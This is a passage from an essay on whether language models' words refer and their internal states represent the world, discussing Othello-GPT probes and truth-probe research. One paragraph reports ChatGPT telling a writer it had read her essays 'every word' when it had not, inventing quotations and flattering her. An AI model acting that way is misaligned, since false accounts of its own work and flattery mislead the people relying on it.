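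Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-line article that made the same mistake, so his only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. His text is still false, because his "Peano" refers to Peano. If a word referred to whatever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the text would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Putnam and Saul Kripke, say that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. He took the name from people who took it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism, because what fixes the reference lies largely outside the speaker's head. Living experts can also fix what a word refers to. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches, and who points at an elm and says "This is a beech", has said something false, because her word "beech" refers to the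 trees that experts call beeches.

Now suppose a language model reads the same one-line article and produces the same sentence. Like Luke, the model has never had anything to do with Peano, which is the usual reason for denying that its "Peano" refers to him. The model receives only strings of letters, but people have used those strings to talk about Peano. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, that history can fix what a word refers to even if the user knows nothing about it.

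Mandelkern and Linzen answer one objection to saying that models' words refer. Their argument doesn't prove that the words do refer, and they don't claim that it does. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community of speakers, so the question is now whether a language model does too. A model converses in much the way that members do, which is some reason to count it as one. But one might say that a member also has to *intend* to use words as the others use them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that models' outputs are meaningless, point out that Kripke himself required whoever picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. If Kripke was right, Luke's case shows that a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it, but not that a word's history is enough by itself to make it refer.

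Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, as long as a small child could have it without any idea of what a speech community is. They leave open whether language models have it. They end by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is a screen that shows him text and sends messages straight from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano.

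Izzy is as cut off from Peano as the octopus is from coconuts. If we think his words refer and the octopus's don't, isolation can't be the reason. But Izzy is a person, and we naturally read his message as coming from someone who wants to get out. So his case can't show whether a word's history would be enough to make it refer without any intention behind it.

### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take on the requirement of intention directly. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

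1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Bender rejects the first claim, as do Hattiangadi and Schoubye. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić find the third claim plausible, partly because training scores particular texts and is not guaranteed to consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over those that convey another. They reject the second claim and argue that it is false of people too.

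Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family *Felidae*". She loses the point because her sentence is false, even though she never meant to mention rats. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind his child of something at school, but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

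On Stone and Stojnić's account, speaking involves an automatic process that selects words from a store in the mind, and it sometimes selects a similar word instead of the right one. The contestant said "rats", rather than mispronouncing "cats", because the process selected "rats", and that word has its usual meaning whatever she had in mind. This also explains why Sita, in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, says something false about the bat in the window. She selected the word for the mammal, and we don't need to add that her intention gave the word its meaning.

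They think something similar happens in a language model. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, with roots in Arabic, and one for noise. During training, neighbouring words such as "tennis" and "serve" push the numbers for some occurrences of "racket" in one direction, while "din" and "banging" push the numbers for others in another. The trained model selects one word or the other because of these differences, which come from how people have used both words, whereas a wave that leaves the shape of the letters "Spain" on a beach hasn't selected a word.

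One can object that the quiz involves a slip by someone who usually says what they mean. It shows that a sentence can be meaningful when the relevant intention is missing on one occasion, but not that a speaker could lack such intentions altogether. Stone and Stojnić's comparison with chess is more helpful here. A chess program never intends to follow the rules, but its outputs are still chess moves, which can be good, bad or illegal, because its designers built it to act in accordance with the rules. If sentences are like chess moves, a system without any intentions can produce them.

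A newly coined name has no earlier uses to fix what it refers to. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald infer that GPT-4 must have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that a friend playing the same game might have meant to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and muddled the facts. They think the text would still be about Robespierre. If they are right, even a new name can refer to someone because the text fits the facts about him.

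### Pretending that a chatbot speaks

Fintan Mallory offers a way to keep using chatbots without deciding any of this. In 2023 he proposed that we make believe the chatbot is a character who can tell us things. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), we can do this without being committed to the view that the chatbot can really speak, just as a child can pretend that a cardboard box puts out fires without being committed to the view that it really can. Mallory draws on Kendall Walton's distinction between make-believe we care about for the story and make-believe we use to deal with the props. *Chatbot apologies* gives the example of Orion: we talk about a hunter in the sky because it helps us point out certain stars. Likewise, we might pretend that a chatbot is telling us the capital of Spain because that is a good way to find out what the capital is.

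*Chatting with Bots* objects that this fictionalist view treats an advanced chatbot as a pocket calculator that makes a better prop. The objection matters to whether chatbots can assert anything, a question that belongs with the evidence on statements made under pressure. It matters less to whether what they say is true. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find camps for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one. Perhaps Klein was only pretending that someone had recommended it, but the pretence was useful because the name on his screen was the name of an actual camp. Someone who thinks the speaker is fictional can accept that, and then has no reason to deny that the sentences are true or false. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also thinks that talking with a chatbot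 amounts to engaging in a fiction, and adds that its text can be useful in reality once people adopt it as their own.

### What would connect a model's internal states with things

The words a language model produces might refer to things even if nothing inside the model stands for anything. In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could be *about* anything if they are connected only to other symbols. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this problem, known as the grounding problem, arises again for the lists of numbers inside a language model.

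"Grounding" can mean tying a word to sights and sounds, to other words, to a database, or to what two speakers have agreed on. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves Harnad's problem, because each ties one representation to another without explaining how any of them is tied to the world. They propose two requirements, drawing on philosophical theories of representation.

To represent something, an internal state must first carry information about it, as smoke does about fire. A language model's states can do so indirectly, because people who deal with things wrote the text it learned from. Most of us can think about enriched uranium in the same way, through what others have said about it. Unlike smoke, a representation can be mistaken, so the state must also have a function that it can fail to perform. Certain brain cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution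 selected them for it, and they misrepresent when they fire with no edge present. Training a model to predict the next token holds it only to a standard within language. They argue that training on human ratings can add a standard that depends on the world, if the raters have to judge whether answers are truthful. A model trained this way fails by that standard when it writes a falsehood. They don't claim that it understands anything or has any conception of truth.

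Raters are an imperfect link between a model and the world, since they sometimes prefer an answer that supports their own mistake. Their ratings also can't be what first makes a sentence capable of being true, because a rater can mark "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true only if it already means something, at least to her. Her rating can still help to explain how a state inside the model comes to be about Madrid.

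### Pictures, robots and web pages

Most leading models now take images as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the octopus argument fragile, because even if it worked against models trained only on text, it would not apply to models that link the word "cat" with pictures of cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images make less difference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. The model would know a great deal about how dogs look and sound, but like a language model, it would have only records of other people's encounters with dogs.

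Putting a language model in a robot also doesn't settle whether its words refer to anything. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room by showing it an object with the words "This is a dax", then rewarding it for carrying out instructions about the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's word is connected with the object, because the agent's training depended on getting the right object. By the same reasoning, a model that uses tools gains a closer connection with things if its training depends on what the tools achieve.

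In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which to show a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece", and when she grew suspicious it insisted that it was reading "every word". It had not retrieved the essay, and it quoted lines she had never written. With a tool that opened the page, ChatGPT could have quoted her correctly, but its claim to have read every word would have meant the same thing. Stone and Stojnić add that this sort of flattery, which keeps people using the product, would be objectionable even if it were true.

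It is more plausible that a model's sentences can be true or false than that they are meaningless. Someone who thinks them meaningless can't call ChatGPT's claim false, and has to say instead that it produced a string which readers are disposed to interpret as a false claim. That position is consistent, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can use it to explain how readers learn from chatbots. But it is a roundabout way to describe what Guinzburg found when she compared the quotations with her essay, and the slips of the tongue remove the main reason for adopting it. The ants' pattern can't be true or false, so something must distinguish the model's sentences from it. The model must produce its words as it does because of how people have used them, which training on human text ensures. It doesn't have to believe or intend anything, or have an internal state that stands for Madrid. The octopus meets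 the condition too, so if it telegraphs that coconuts are poisonous, it has sent the islanders a falsehood, even if it has no idea what a coconut is.

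## Othello-GPT: can predicting text produce a representation of the world?

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then searched its internal activity for a representation of the board. They gave the model no rules and no picture of a board, so it was in much the same position as the octopus.

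In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a player may move to C5 therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which may have flipped several times. A list of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", doesn't include colours or flips.

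The model's vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square a player can move to (the four in the centre are occupied from the start). The main version learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so the games contained no strategy to imitate. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues tested for memorisation anyway. Every game begins with one of four moves, so they trained another copy of the model without games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

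### Finding the board and changing it

To look for the board, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. They fed Othello-GPT partial games, recorded the numbers passing through its layers, and trained probes to tell from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on an untrained copy of the network were wrong about 26%. (They did better than guessing because even a random network preserves some information about the moves.)

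A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence that the model represents the board than it seems, because a probe may compute a property instead of reading it from the model, as Nanda warns in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The moves completely determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the model and work out the board itself, even if the model didn't represent it.

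Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the model. If the moves so far had left a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the model finish its computation. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because the model partly reversed it using information from earlier layers. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

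In another thousand tests, they altered the board to a position that no legal game could reach. The average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model's moves suited the altered boards. It is hard to see how memorizing past games could explain that.

The remaining weakness was that the successful probes were fairly complex, while simpler "linear" probes, which only weigh and add up the model's internal numbers, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the linear probes had been trained to detect black and white discs, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black and white take turns, so a disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with each move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours"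 and "empty" were correct up to 99.6% of the time.

This also made interventions much simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors. The researchers could also erase a disc from the board, with 0.02 errors. The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent, not on their colours. The code the model learned in training therefore suited the task better than the one the first researchers looked for.

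### Does Othello-GPT represent the board?

Whether these states *represent* the board depends on what representation requires. Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against several philosophical theories of representation. Four of these theories set conditions that the Othello experiments can test: carrying information, having a causal role, matching the structure of what is represented, and having the right selected function.

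A state carries information about something if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once we know Y. If a square is equally likely to be black or white, the uncertainty is one bit. If a model's state always matches the square's color, knowing the state removes that uncertainty, so the state carries one bit of information about the square. The probes show that Othello-GPT's states carry a lot of information about the board. But so does a written list of moves, and nobody thinks that the paper it is written on represents the board to itself.

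The state must therefore also help produce the system's behavior in a way that fits the state's content. The information on a map of Toronto guides Yetman when he uses the map to find his way around the city, but not when he uses it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but that information doesn't affect where he walks. The interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT meets this condition, because altering one disc changes the predicted moves to those that the altered board allows.

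The evidence for matching structure is weaker. On a map, distances between symbols correspond to distances between places. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' settings for each square, the points formed something like a grid, but probes on an untrained network also produced a jumbled grid. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that structure alone can't determine what a state represents, since different things may be related in the same way. If we rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, for example, C5 becomes F4 and every legal game becomes another legal game, so a pattern of relations that fits the board fits the rotated board equally well. We can tell which square is which only from the pattern's connection with the words "C5" and "F4".

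Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's states selected functions, much as evolution gave certain brain cells the function of detecting edges, because training keeps weights that reduce error. Unlike mutations, adjustments to a model's weights aren't random, but they don't think this matters, since in both cases a state is there because of what it does. On this account, Othello-GPT's states have the function of tracking the discs, which helps the model predict legal moves. The states can also fail to do this, as when researchers make the model treat E6 as black and its moves are wrong for the actual game.

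Yetman sets slightly different conditions. For him, a state is a representation if it carries information the system can use, if using that information enables the system to behave robustly, and if the state is part of the mechanism producing this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it, as when Othello-GPT succeeded with an opening it had never seen. He doesn't require matching structure or a history of selection. Othello-GPT seems to represent the board on his account as well.

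### A patchwork of rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do that, because it would need about one layer per move, and it has eight layers for games of up to sixty moves. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, suggest that it relies instead on many separate rules, each of which applies only in particular circumstances.

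The model also seems to use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. By then there are fewer empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so it may be possible to find the legal moves without the whole board. But changing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so Othello-GPT apparently uses both the board and shortcuts.

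A network can also learn a general method rather than a patchwork. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could solve the new ones too, by placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there.

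A patchwork of different tricks can still produce a representation, but it might be less dependable than a single method. Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised tests of this, inspired by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result in the theory of formal languages. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, allow exactly the same continuations. A model with a coherent picture of the board should therefore treat the two lists alike, even if one is much more common in its training data.

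According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to games, logic puzzles and navigation. Models that did well on older tests varied in how coherently they represented the world, and the results for city maps were poor. A low error rate doesn't show that a model that gives directions has a good map, because it could choose a possible turn almost every time and still allow different turns at the same corner depending on the route it took there.

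### Predicting well by tracking something hidden

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the premise that a system represents only what its training rewarded it for representing. Its training scored only its predicted moves, yet it came to represent the board. Rewarding legal moves does *indirectly* reward tracking the board, since legality depends on the board. But if indirect rewards count, the premise no longer helps the argument against language models, because predicting text may indirectly reward tracking many things.

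This is one of Goldstein and Levinstein's four replies to the objection that language models don't represent the world because nobody trains them to. Another is that the objection proves too much. Human thinking also involves a good deal of pattern recognition, and people are happy to say that an image classifier trained on patterns represents features of the world. A third is that language models acquire abilities nobody trained them for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt, though such an ability might not involve any representation. The fourth, that researchers have found representations inside models, is the most persuasive because we don't have to guess from the training task what a model will contain.

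Tracking the truth can serve some other goal. A bookmaker who cares only about money will still lose it if she has no idea which horses are fast. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for true beliefs as such, but an animal that is wrong about where the cliff edge is will do badly at both. But selection doesn't always favour accuracy. If food were always on the left, an animal that always turned left would do as well as one that looked for it, with less effort. Likewise, whether training produces a representation depends on how much the task requires one, which may be why Othello-GPT takes shortcuts late in the game.

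A simple example shows how prediction can require tracking something hidden. Suppose I pick one of two coins at random and toss it repeatedly. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A program sees the results but not the coin, and has to predict the next toss. If the first two tosses are heads, the probability of that result was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the first coin and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with the second. The probability that I am tossing the first coin is therefore

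0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.941

and the best prediction gives heads a probability of

0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 ≈ 0.765.

On the logarithmic measure that developers use in training, a program that ignored the earlier tosses and gave heads a 50% chance would have an average error of 0.69 on the third toss, compared with 0.55 for the best program. Training would push a program towards giving heads a 76.5% chance. If q is the probability that I picked the first coin, the probability of heads is 0.2 + 0.6q, so each prediction corresponds to exactly one value of q. A program that predicts 76.5% must therefore contain something equivalent to being 94% sure that I picked the first coin, although the training data never mentioned the coins.

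A sceptic could object to "something equivalent", because the program could get the same answers by counting how many more heads than tails it has seen. If the difference is d, the odds in favour of the first coin are 4 to the power of d, so two more heads than tails give odds of 16 to 1. The program may therefore represent a tally of past results and not the coin. One reply appeals to selected function. The tally is useful only because it indicates which coin I am tossing. If both coins had been fair, it would not have helped predict the next toss, and training would not have favoured keeping it.

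Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. These are processes with hidden states that influence what an observer sees, as if someone sometimes swapped the coin between tosses for one with a different bias. Shai and colleagues calculated the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after seeing each sequence. The transformers learned to arrange their internal activity in the same geometric pattern as these probabilities, even when the pattern was a fractal. Their activity also contained information about the future beyond the next token.

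### Text or world

The board that Othello-GPT represents is a very limited example of a world. A program generated the 20 million games it was trained on, so no physical board was involved. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves observe that Othello's rules are like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, and they doubt that tracking these rules is enough for a model of physical processes. A sceptic might accept everything so far and still say that Othello-GPT represents only a complicated property of lists of moves. Yetman argues that representations partly drive what language models do, but is neutral on whether they represent only text or also the wider world.

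Real places make a better test. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed models from the Llama-2 family, which had learned only from text. A linear probe could estimate where a city or landmark was on the map from the model's activity after its name, and when an event happened from the activity after the event's name. The estimates closely matched the real locations and dates, and this held when the researchers varied the prompt. They also identified individual units in the network that encoded positions in space or time. Goldstein and Levinstein also report these experiments.

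These probes show that the models contain information about places and that this information has the right structure. To show that a model uses the information when it writes about places, we would also need interventions like those on Othello-GPT. But it would be odd to describe the information as only grammatical, because Seville is south of Madrid regardless of what anyone writes.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) found something similar with colours, which computers encode as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. They gave GPT-3, another model trained only on text, examples pairing the names of reddish colours with their numbers, and it could then match the names of bluish colours with theirs. Goldstein and Levinstein think this worked because GPT-3's colour concepts were related to one another in much the same way as the colours themselves, so a few examples were enough to match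 the concepts to the colours.

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, gets from one representation to another. Goldstein and Levinstein report that, when writing poetry, the model activated features for rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to them. It could also answer a question by combining facts it had stored separately. The same internal features responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the model handled only the last step. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model represents only strings of words, since a sentence and its Chinese translation share their subject matter but no words.

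Newer tools for reading a model's activity are more flexible but not always easier to trust. *Activation oracles*, which Karvonen and colleagues described in 2026, are language models trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods partly address the worry that researchers impose their own categories on a model. But an oracle is close to the extreme case Nanda warned about, a probe powerful enough to work out the answer itself, so its answers need checking by intervention at least as much as a simple probe's do.

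Ruyant denies that language models directly represent the world. He draws on the philosophy of science, where a model is something people use to reach conclusions about something else, as they use a map to learn about a city. What a map represents depends on the norms for using it. If a tourist uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels, it doesn't become a map of Brussels. On his view, a language model represents a class of *appropriate text*, which its makers define by choosing the training data and deciding which answers to reward. Someone who treats its output as a direct description of the world misuses it, much as the tourist misuses her map.

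He gives three reasons. First, tokens are often pieces of words, and a piece of a word doesn't stand for a part of the world. Some models, for example, split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Second, developers train language models on text, whereas they would train a model of molecules on data about molecules. Third, developers call them models *of language*.

None of this rules out internal states that represent the world. A court stenographer's transcript represents what people said in court, not the robbery they described, but the stenographer may still have a good idea of what happened. Ruyant asks what the model represents for its users, while Goldstein and Levinstein ask what its internal states represent. The point about pieces of words is a weak objection to the claim that these states represent the world, because Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read the model's activity at the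 last token of a place name, when the model has had a chance to combine the pieces. The point about training data depends on the assumption that a system trained on text can represent only text, which is what we are trying to find out.

A better version of the sceptical reply concerns what would count as a mistake. Suppose most texts wrongly place a town in the north of its country, and a model's internal state does too. The state is inaccurate if it represents where the town is, but accurate if it represents what people write about the town. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that pre-training sets a standard only within language, so they would presumably say the state represents what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein think that predicting words can select for tracking features of the external world, which favours the view that it represents the town's location.

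The coins suggest a way to decide. The tally of heads was useful because of the coin, and a state that tracks where towns are is useful because most people who write about towns describe real places. If they made up locations at random, the state would not improve prediction, and training would not reinforce it. So it seems that the state's function is to track where towns are, and that it is wrong in this case. But this argument works only for subjects where the facts shape what people write.

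### When most texts are wrong

Suppose that 70% of the texts that say how long a goldfish can remember things repeat the myth that it is three seconds, and the other 30% say months. If a model gives the myth a probability of p, its average error is

−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest, at about 0.61, when p is 0.7. A model that gave the myth only 1%, because it is false, would have an average error of about 3.2. Pre-training therefore pushes the model towards 70%, and if it then picks its words according to these probabilities, it will repeat the myth seven times out of ten. This is so whether it has an excellent representation of goldfish or none at all.

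The coin I picked determined how the tosses tended to fall, so a good predictor had to track it. But what people write about goldfish memory depends much more on what they *believe* than on what goldfish can remember. The model can do better than 70% only by using more information about the text it is continuing. The myth is less likely in text by a fish biologist and more likely in a cartoon, so prediction rewards the model for telling writers apart. It may also reward tracking the truth about goldfish, which helps predict what the biologist writes, but it doesn't reward the model for stating that truth when the writer would not.

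For the same reason, we can't infer from a model's false statements that it represents nothing. Yetman imagines using his map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way. He would get lost repeatedly, but he would still have an accurate map.

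## Reading true and false inside a model: do truth probes find beliefs?

A model could write that goldfish have a three-second memory and still contain a state that marks the claim as false. Representationalists hold that beliefs are inner states that help produce behaviour, so on their view such a state might be a belief. Researchers use *truth probes* to look for these states. The probes work like those used to find the Othello board, but they are meant to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.

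### From labelled statements to a direction

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe that year. Azaria and Mitchell started with 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest were false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They fed each statement to a language model, OPT-6.7b, and recorded the model's internal numbers at one layer for the last token, the only token whose numbers can reflect the whole sentence.

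The probe was a small neural network that received these numbers, but not the statement, and output a number between 0 and 1. Training brought its outputs close to the labels, 1 for true and 0 for false. A probe that had only learned something about animals would fail on cities, so Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, their probes correctly classified 69% to 97% of the statements on the left-out subject. The best results were for capitals, which overlapped with the statements about cities. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) object that such work often relies on artificial statements, so it may reveal little about the text a model writes itself.

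Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler probe, for which Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the formula. It takes the average of the lists of numbers for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

θ = average(true) − average(false)

The result, θ, is a *direction* in the model's activity. To classify a new statement, the probe multiplies each number in the statement's list by the corresponding number in θ and adds up the products. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and that true statements averaged (2, 1) and false ones (−2, −1). Then θ would be (4, 2), and a new statement at (1, −1) would score 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. The probe would classify it as true because the score is above zero.

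Marks and Tegmark also asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and shifted its activity along the direction while it processed the statement. This made the model more likely to call a false statement true, so the direction affected the model's answers as well as being readable by an outside observer.

### A probe without labels

Whoever labels the statements decides what counts as true, and a probe trained on the labels may end up reflecting those decisions. Burns and colleagues (2022) therefore designed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The probe gives the statement a probability p(x⁺) and its negation a probability p(x⁻), and training reduces this quantity:

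(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

A probe that gave "The earth is flat" 0.9 and "The earth is not flat" 0.8 would have a loss of 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13, mostly because it treated both as probably true. If it gave each of them 0.5, the first term would be zero, but the second would still be 0.25. The second term is there to stop the probe from giving both statements 0.5. With 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.01.

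The loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1 or the reverse, so a low loss doesn't show which of the two is true. Someone has to decide afterwards which end of the probe's scale means "true". We also can't read the probe's output as the model's degree of belief. If a model were 60% confident that a statement was true, a probe that gave the statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16, so training would push the probe towards 0.99 and 0.01.

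Burns and colleagues' probes often did better than asking the model. But many features besides truth satisfy the formula. A probe that detected the word "not" could give every ordinary statement 1 and every negated one 0, for a loss of exactly zero, whether or not the statements were true. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activity for each group before training. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about science and companies, and the probes reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. According to Schouten and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that every probe of this type has a counterpart that picks out an arbitrary feature and has the same loss.

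### Losing track of "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained hardly any negations. To test whether the probes detected truth or something correlated with it, Levinstein and Herrmann turned statements like "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes were right about 81% to 83% of the original scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, so the negation apparently changed some of the probes' classifications, but not enough of them.

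Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The training data included the positive version of every test statement, yet the probes' accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that happened to go with truth. This could be something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not".

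*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that whether probes fail on negated statements depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple positive statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored false negated statements as true and true ones as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well. Levinstein and Herrmann had examined three of LLaMA 30b's sixty layers, all near the end, so their results don't rule out a more general signal in other layers.

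Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal by arguing that models have two relevant directions. In a simplified picture, each direction gives every statement a score. The first score is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is the same for positive statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. Both scores work equally well on positive statements, so a probe trained only on those may add them together. True positive statements then get 2 and false ones −2, while all negated statements get 0. If the probe gives more weight to the second score, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on both positive and negated statements prevents this because only the first score separates true from false in both groups.

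Researchers can easily add negated statements to a dataset, but it is much harder to separate truth from other features that go with it, such as being widely believed or easy to look up. They can only use statements whose truth they already know, and most of those are also widely believed. Myths help, because a probe that detected popularity would classify "goldfish have a three-second memory" as true. But researchers can't label statements that experts disagree about, and those are often the ones where we would most like to know what a model takes to be true.

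### Four criteria for a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann's results left open what a successful probe would have to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They accept that many theories of belief don't require any particular inner state, and that we usually infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows, for example, presumably thinks rain is more likely. They think this method would work badly for language models, which can't receive the dollar. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

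*Accuracy* means that a probe's readings should mostly be true where we expect the model to have true beliefs. A state that reliably separated true from false statements about capital cities would pass, while one that marked "Paris is in France" as false half the time would fail. The state could lack a clear reading for "Humans have free will" and still pass. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming she is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but we wouldn't assume she is right about monetary policy. They require truth rather than just reasonable belief because they want beliefs to help explain why language models succeed at their tasks.

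A state could be accurate about simple sentences but lack *coherence*. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, in either order. It shouldn't mark "Seven is larger than two" as true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. We can test coherence even when nobody knows the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

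Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes respond coherently to context. For example, a probe's reading for the picture description "The children are wet" should rise if the model has first read that four children are playing in water, but not if it has first read a string of random characters. In tests on Llama 2 and OLMo models, the probes generally responded to relevant sentences, but irrelevant material often shifted their readings too. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context also changes the truth direction, by an amount that depends on the layer.

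*Uniformity* requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that one probe could read it for cities, plants and the sizes of numbers. If a high reading meant "true" for cities but "false" for plants, we wouldn't know what it meant for a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would say it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

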